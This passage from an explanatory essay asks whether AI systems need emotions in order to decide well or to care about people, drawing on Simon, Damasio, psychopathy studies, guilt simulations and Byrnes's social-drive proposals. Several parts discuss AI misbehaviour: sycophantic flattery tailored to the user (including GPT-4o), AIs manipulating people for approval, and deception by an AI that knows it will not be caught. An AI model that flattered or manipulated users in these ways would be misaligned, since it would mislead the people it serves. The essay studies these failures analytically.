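But the model was also using that knowledge successfully, because it was getting the approval that its training rewarded. Showing a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, could help distinguish a failure of understanding from a use of it. If the model criticises the stranger's plan and praises the user's, it can identify the flaws and is fitting its answer to what the user would like to hear. If it praises both, it may be a poor judge of business plans.

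Better social understanding would not remove the first kind of flattery and might make it worse. The praise in 2025 was easy to spot because it was indiscriminate. An assistant that had spent a year with Amir would know that he distrusts compliments but likes to hear that he has been fair to everyone, so it could flatter him without his noticing.

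## Does an AI need emotions of its own to decide well or to care?

The assistant that flatters Amir understands him well enough, but it has no reason to put his interests ahead of his approval. Emotions give people many such reasons, so some researchers think an AI would need something like emotions before it could care about anyone. Others go further and think an agent without emotions couldn't even manage its own affairs.

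### Emotion as an interruption

Suppose Amir's assistant is compiling a long report when it gets a message that a client is about to cancel a contract. If it always finished one task before looking at the next, it would read the message too late, but if it stopped to weigh every message against all of its goals, it would never finish the report.

In 1967, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that any agent with many goals and limited time has to stop working on a goal once the result is good enough or more effort looks hopeless. It also needs a background process that takes little computation, notices urgent events and interrupts whatever the agent is doing. Simon thought emotion does this second job in people. A sudden noise, for example, grabs a person's attention, rouses the body and replaces the current goal with a more pressing one.

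Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher took the argument further in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981). A robot in an unpredictable world would keep acquiring new motives and would not have time to consider them all, so it would need quick, fallible rules for deciding which ones deserve attention. Some motives would break through even when it was trying to concentrate on something else. Sloman and Croucher thought that emotional states consist largely of such interruptions, as when someone can't stop thinking about a slander while trying to write to a client. On this view, designers don't have to add emotions to a robot, because the mechanisms that manage its motives already produce them.

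Sloman later warned against concluding that the robot needs the emotions themselves. A computer that runs many programs at once can become so overloaded that it spends nearly all its time switching between them. Running many programs at once is a useful ability, but the computer would be better off without this side effect.

The argument gives good reason to think that an agent needs some control over its attention, but such control doesn't require bodily change or feeling. A phone has a little of it when it interrupts a film to warn of a low battery. The need for this control also depends on how limited the agent is. An AI that can run many copies of itself could assign one to read messages, although something would still have to decide when that copy should interrupt the others.

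### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a stronger claim, that people rely on bodily feelings to make decisions. He based it on patients with brain damage. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had surgery to remove a brain tumour and damaged tissue from the frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list the options in a difficult social situation and their likely consequences. But he lost his job, put his savings into a bad venture and went through two divorces, and he seemed to feel little about any of it. Damasio proposed that when someone considers an option, the brain revives the bodily state that followed similar choices in the past, and this marks the option as promising or dangerous before careful reasoning starts. He called this the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily).

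In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues published a test of such decisions, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players get $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing what is in them:

| Decks | Gains over ten cards | Losses over ten cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1,000 | $1,250 | $250 down |
| C and D | $500 | $250 | $250 up |

Healthy players sampled every deck and gradually moved to C and D, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to A and B. In 1997, the same group reported that healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, when they still couldn't say which decks were bad. The six patients never sweated in anticipation, and three of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

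Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004 by asking healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. The earlier researchers had asked more general questions about what players knew and felt about the game. Players who chose well could nearly always explain why, and they often knew which decks were better before they chose them consistently. So the task doesn't show that players' bodies respond to the difference between the decks before the players are conscious of it.

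Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may have chosen badly because they were slow to give up an early preference. The bad decks look better at first, because they pay more per card and the heavy losses come later. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks lost money early on, and patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people.

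Damasio's group replied that the hypothesis doesn't require the bodily signals to be unconscious. But people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that largely prevents emotions from changing heart rate or sweating, also did well on the task. Damasio can explain this, because he always allowed that the brain can represent a bodily state without producing it. But if a representation is enough, it's hard to see why a machine would need a body. A program that kept a running average of each deck's payouts would soon prefer C and D.

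Elliot's life is better evidence for Damasio's view than the card game is. It suggests that foreseeing consequences isn't enough to decide well, and that something must also determine how much they matter and when to stop deliberating. A machine could do this with estimates of value and a stopping rule. Disagreement about whether such estimates are emotions may be only about the word.

### McCarthy's robots

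John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, argued in a 1995 lecture on making robots conscious of their mental states that robots should be able to examine their own beliefs and goals and reason about emotions, but that nobody should give them human-like ones. Human emotions depend partly on chemicals in the blood that alter a person's thinking whether or not the person wants them to, and McCarthy saw no reason to copy this in robots. He also worried that people might come to pity or resent robots with such emotions.

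In John McCarthy's short story *The Robot and the Baby* (2001), a neglected baby is dying for lack of love, and the household robot's designers have deliberately made it unable to love. The robot calculates that the baby will probably die unless someone appears to love him, so it decides to simulate love and looks after him well.

McCarthy's view is compatible with Simon's, since a robot can have an interrupt that works nothing like fear. The story also shows that the difficulty has moved to the robot's goals. The robot saves the baby because its programmers gave it a goal that made his life matter, and without such a goal it could have made the same prediction and let him die.

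### Understanding without concern

People with psychopathy are the standard example of people who can make such predictions and not care. They are callous and often manipulative, feel little guilt and tend to act on impulse. In 2003, researchers showed prisoners photographs of people's eyes and asked what each person was thinking or feeling. Prisoners with psychopathy did as well as the others. Yet in an earlier study, prisoners with psychopathy sweated less than other prisoners when shown pictures of people in distress, although they reacted normally to threatening pictures.

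Later experiments suggest that people with psychopathy can take another person's point of view but tend not to do it automatically. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands that touched each other lovingly, rejected each other or caused pain. Brain areas that respond to one's own touch, movement and emotion were less active in them than in other men. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. In 2018, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues had 106 prisoners count dots in a picture of a room that also contained a person. Most people are slower at this when the person in the picture would see a different number of dots than they do, even though what that person sees is irrelevant to the task. Prisoners who scored higher for psychopathy were slowed less, but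 they generally answered correctly when asked what the person could see.

These results support the distinction between cognitive empathy and concern, but they don't isolate the cause. Lack of empathy is one of the criteria for diagnosing psychopathy, so the patients were partly selected for being callous. Most participants were in prison, and their ability to read others isn't fully intact, since they tend to be worse at recognising fear. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, notes in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that people with psychopathy also often have blunted emotions in general, poor self-control and a taste for extreme risks. So we can't tell from these results what would happen to a person who lacked only concern. They do show that a mind can learn a great deal about other people's feelings without gaining much motivation to help.

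### Machines with something to lose

In a 2019 paper, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed making robots vulnerable by building them from soft materials full of sensors. The robots would have to practise homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables, such as energy or temperature, within the limits a system needs to survive. Losing a game does not harm a chess program, but a robot that could be damaged or run out of energy would have a stake in what it did. Man and Damasio thought this could lead to something like feelings.

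A stake in its own survival wouldn't make a robot kind, however. It might simply compete with people for electricity. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, warned that an AI with only cognitive empathy would resemble a sociopath. They proposed that a vulnerable machine should learn to understand others' harm in terms of harm to itself, so that their suffering would affect it directly.

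In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Man tested part of this idea in simulations. They trained pairs of simple agents to keep their own energy near an ideal level. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's energy level. In another, the partner's state also affected its own. Across three simple environments, the agents learned to help only when their partner's state affected their own.

Suppose two agents function best with 10 units of energy. One has 8 and the other has 2. Distress is the square of the shortfall, so it is 4 for the first and 64 for the second. If the first agent eats a unit of food, its distress falls by 3. If it gives the food away, its partner's distress falls by 15. The first agent gains nothing by sharing if it only observes its partner's distress, but it will share if more than one fifth of that distress counts as its own.

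The result therefore follows closely from the agents' design, but it shows that giving an agent information about its partner's need doesn't give it a motive to help. Even without coupling, an agent might share food today if it expected to need its partner's help tomorrow. Coupling doesn't guarantee help either, because an agent that could move out of range might prefer to escape the distress, like the parents in Batson's example who were upset by a crying infant but not sympathetic to it.

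### Guilt in simple agents

Unlike coupling, which makes an agent suffer with its partner, guilt makes it suffer for what it has done. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) asked whether guilt could survive among agents that copy whoever scores best. Their agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A guilty agent gives up points after defecting, and some guilty agents then start to cooperate. Agents with non-social guilt give up points no matter what their partner does, while those with social guilt do so only if their partner feels guilty too. Agents can also lose points for checking whether their partner feels guilty.

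Suppose an agent loses 1 point each time it cooperates and its partner gains 2, guilt takes away 1 point, checking takes away none, and two agents meet for ten rounds. Two agents with social guilt both defect in the first round, lose a point each to guilt, then cooperate nine times and end with 8 points each. Two agents that always defect end with 0. But an agent with non-social guilt that meets a constant defector ends with −10, while the defector ends with 18.

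If every agent can meet every other, the strategies replace one another in a cycle. Social guilt beats constant defection, non-social guilt beats social guilt because its agents lose no payoff to checking, and defectors exploit non-social guilt once it is common. Social guilt does best when checking lowers an agent's payoff only slightly and guilt lowers it about as much as cooperating does. When agents meet only their neighbours in a network, cooperative agents form clusters that protect them from defectors. Guilt then survives across a wider range of payoff losses, and even the non-social kind can persist.

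This shows that an agent with guilt can outcompete one without it, so building guilt into machines need not disadvantage them. It doesn't show that they would care about anyone, since the guilty agents succeed by earning more points. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock also doubts that the model transfers easily to real AI. The simulated agents lose points for their guilt, whereas a chatbot loses nothing by apologising, and a badly behaved one could fake remorse and then do the same thing again.

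The newest work tries to base the strength of artificial guilt on human data. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too. The participants regularly rated their happiness on a scale from 0 to 100. From these ratings, Mehta and Shah estimated that participants felt 1.118 points worse about each bad result for a partner when they had made the choice themselves than when they had not.

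They then trained pairs of agents on a similar game. Whenever an agent's gamble left its partner with less than the lottery's average payout, it lost the shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight:

| Guilt weight | How often agents chose the safe option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118, from the human data | 46% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48% |

Mehta and Shah conclude that the scale of a human moral signal can make agents behave more like people, but the evidence for this is weak. The standard error of the guilt estimate was 7.39, more than six times the estimate itself, so the data are compatible with no guilt at all (p = 0.44). The estimate was in points of happiness per bad result, but the game used it as a multiplier on lost winnings. Since the agents became more cautious with each increase in the weight, trying a weight of 1.2 might have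 matched people even better. An agent that chose "safe" at random 48% of the time would also match this measure perfectly, without any guilt. The experiment does show that a guilt penalty can make learning agents much more careful with a partner's money.

### Does empathy come free with learning?

In all of these simulations, programmers wrote the coupling or the guilt into the agents. Millidge argues that something similar could arise without being programmed. An animal receives simple rewards, such as the taste of food, but has to judge many situations it has never been in. Its brain therefore learns a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a situation will be from the brain's internal description of it. A brain that describes the world efficiently will use much the same description for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain". The reward model has learned that the first is bad, so it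 will tend, in a sense mistakenly, to rate the second as bad too. Even a purely selfish creature would then be motivated to relieve another's pain.

Millidge thinks this explains why people empathise most with those who resemble them, and why empathy seems widespread among mammals. Rats, for instance, will refuse to press a lever for food if doing so also shocks another rat. An AI with a learned reward model might acquire empathy for people in the same way. Training on human writing would make its descriptions of our lives more like its descriptions of its own, although life in a data centre would make them less alike.

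In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies with an example about food. Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make anyone keep liking feta after tasting it. The brain can tell them apart, and the reward model learns a separate value for each. Similarly, when Byrnes eats tofu, he tastes it and feels full, but when his friend Ahmed eats it, Byrnes tastes nothing and stays hungry. A learner that can distinguish these situations will soon stop expecting any reward when Ahmed eats.

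Suppose a baby's reward model rates being hugged at 10 and, by association, seeing someone else hugged at 8. If seeing hugs brings no reward and the estimate drops by a tenth each time, it will be below 1 after twenty hugs. Byrnes accepts that such spillover happens briefly, and that thinking about Ahmed's happiness uses some of the same neurons as being happy oneself, but he denies that this overlap provides a lasting motive. A good example comes from one of his readers, who vividly imagines the opponent's dismay after turning a losing game around, and chuckles.

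Another reader objected that the association would not fade in small children, because they depend on their parents and so other people's happiness really does predict their own. Byrnes answered that it should then fade when they grow up. He gave the example of driving, which he wasn't allowed to do as a child but started without a second thought once he was old enough.

Byrnes's argument is convincing for a creature that keeps learning, but less so for an AI that stops learning after training, because any spillover left at that point would stay. Claude's internal workings don't clearly support either side. Millidge thinks it would be wasteful for a mind to represent its own feelings and other people's entirely separately, and Claude does reuse the same emotion vectors for itself and for other characters. But it has nearly unrelated sets of vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker,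 and that kind of separation would let a reward model treat them differently.

### Kindness as an innate drive

If empathy doesn't arise automatically, human kindness needs another source. Byrnes thinks it comes from specific innate drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view that the brain has two systems. One learns from experience, and the other, which is mostly hardwired, sends the rewards that determine the first system's goals.

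Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, describes a hardwired circuit that could reward kindness. Suppose Amir sees Joan crying. Innate detectors register that he is attending to a person, and his brain produces a brief echo of the distress he associates with her. If his brain has her marked as a friend, the echo counts as bad, and if it has her marked as an enemy, it counts as good. The more strongly his body reacts to her, which reflects how much she matters to him, the larger the resulting reward or penalty. The effect also depends on whether she is thinking about him:

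| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want her to be happy | Approval reward: I want her to be pleased with me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want her to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight with her |

Byrnes's account differs from Millidge's in where the generalisation happens. Evolution could give the brain a detector for a spider in plain view, but not for one that someone knows is behind the sofa. If the learned reward model alone generalised from the first case to the second, people who shut their eyes would find that nothing bad happened and learn to relax. So Byrnes thinks the hardwired system itself has learned to respond to the thought of a spider, and sends a real penalty each time. In the same way, the thought of Joan's distress triggers a real penalty in Amir even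 when she is at home, so he never unlearns his response.

Approval reward works through the same circuit. When Joan thanks Amir and looks pleased, her pleasure is about him, and it rewards him. According to *Social drives 2* (2025), this explains why people seek credit and status and follow the norms of those they admire. Imagining someone's approval brings a fainter reward, and Byrnes suspects many people do this thousands of times a day. He thinks pride grows out of this habit, and that it helps explain why people often behave well when nobody will find out.

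Byrnes explains one kind of psychopathy with the same circuit. If someone's body barely reacts to other people, all four rewards are weak, while hunger and other drives are unaffected.

The account uses a single mechanism to explain a lot of behaviour, but much of that mechanism is hypothetical. Byrnes says nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark people as friends or enemies. An engineer could still build something like the circuit even if human brains turned out to work differently.

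### What else comes with human drives

An engineer who copied these drives faithfully would also copy their flaws. Byrnes thinks that when someone makes our life worse, our brain shifts that person towards "enemy". Joan's promotion made Carla's life worse, so on this view Joan's humiliation would feel good to Carla, and she could take revenge even if she gained nothing else from it.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) would therefore leave out the two enemy rewards, perhaps by permanently fixing the setting at "friend". He thinks sympathy for the victim and some planning are enough for an AI to stop a bully without spite. But the circuit works by briefly echoing other people's feelings, so an AI that couldn't feel spite might fail to recognise it in Carla. He considers giving the AI a very small amount of spite, or including it only during training.

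Removing spite wouldn't remove envy or status-seeking, because the desire for approval can produce both. Carla wanted her managers to admire her, and they admired Joan instead. An AI that craved approval might compete for credit with its users or with other AIs. A powerful one might manipulate people into adoring it.

Sympathy has drawbacks too. Since seeing another person's pain is unpleasant, sympathy reward encourages people to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. An AI with poorly aimed sympathy might ignore people or worry about teddy bears. If sympathy were its only motive, it might put everyone on a drip of pleasant drugs against their will. Byrnes hopes that approval reward would restrain the AI, as he thinks it does people, by making it take pride in respecting people's wishes.

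That pride might not last in an AI that nobody could catch or punish. Byrnes says he is honest partly because he pictures himself being caught in a lie, and a very capable AI might know that it wouldn't be caught. But people can care about how a fictional character would judge them, and they gain nothing by deceiving someone who doesn't exist. Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but not automatically.

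### Morality learned from culture

Language models may not need any of this circuitry, because their training text already contains a vast record of people being kind, feeling guilty and scolding each other. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes imagines an optimist who objects that humans and language models are both evidence against his fear that very powerful AI will be ruthless by default. A commenter on the post suggests that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as further training makes it better at pursuing them.

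Byrnes doesn't think the decency of today's models is much evidence of how the brain-like AI he describes would behave. Human writing comes from people with social drives, and a model that imitates them can reproduce the results of those drives without having them. He expects this to stop working for an AI that gets its abilities from pursuing rewards instead of from imitation. In July 2026 he argued that language models still get most of their power from imitation, so by his own account the optimist could be right about them for now.

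The flattering version of GPT-4o is a small piece of evidence for his worry. It had been trained on as much writing about honest friendship as the previous version, but a change in its rewards was enough to make it tell people what they wanted to hear. The change didn't turn it into a sociopath, though, and OpenAI could reverse it. A model seems to acquire real dispositions from culture, which later training can strengthen or weaken. The same is partly true of people, although they also have drives that an employer's training can't change.

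These dispositions can also guide a model without resembling human emotions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives can be safe without being human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. An assistant that refused to spread unproven accusations only because it followed a rule would still protect Joan from Carla's story. Whether it also cared about Joan would depend on what it did when no rule applied, for example whether it used a spare moment to ask Amir how she was coping.
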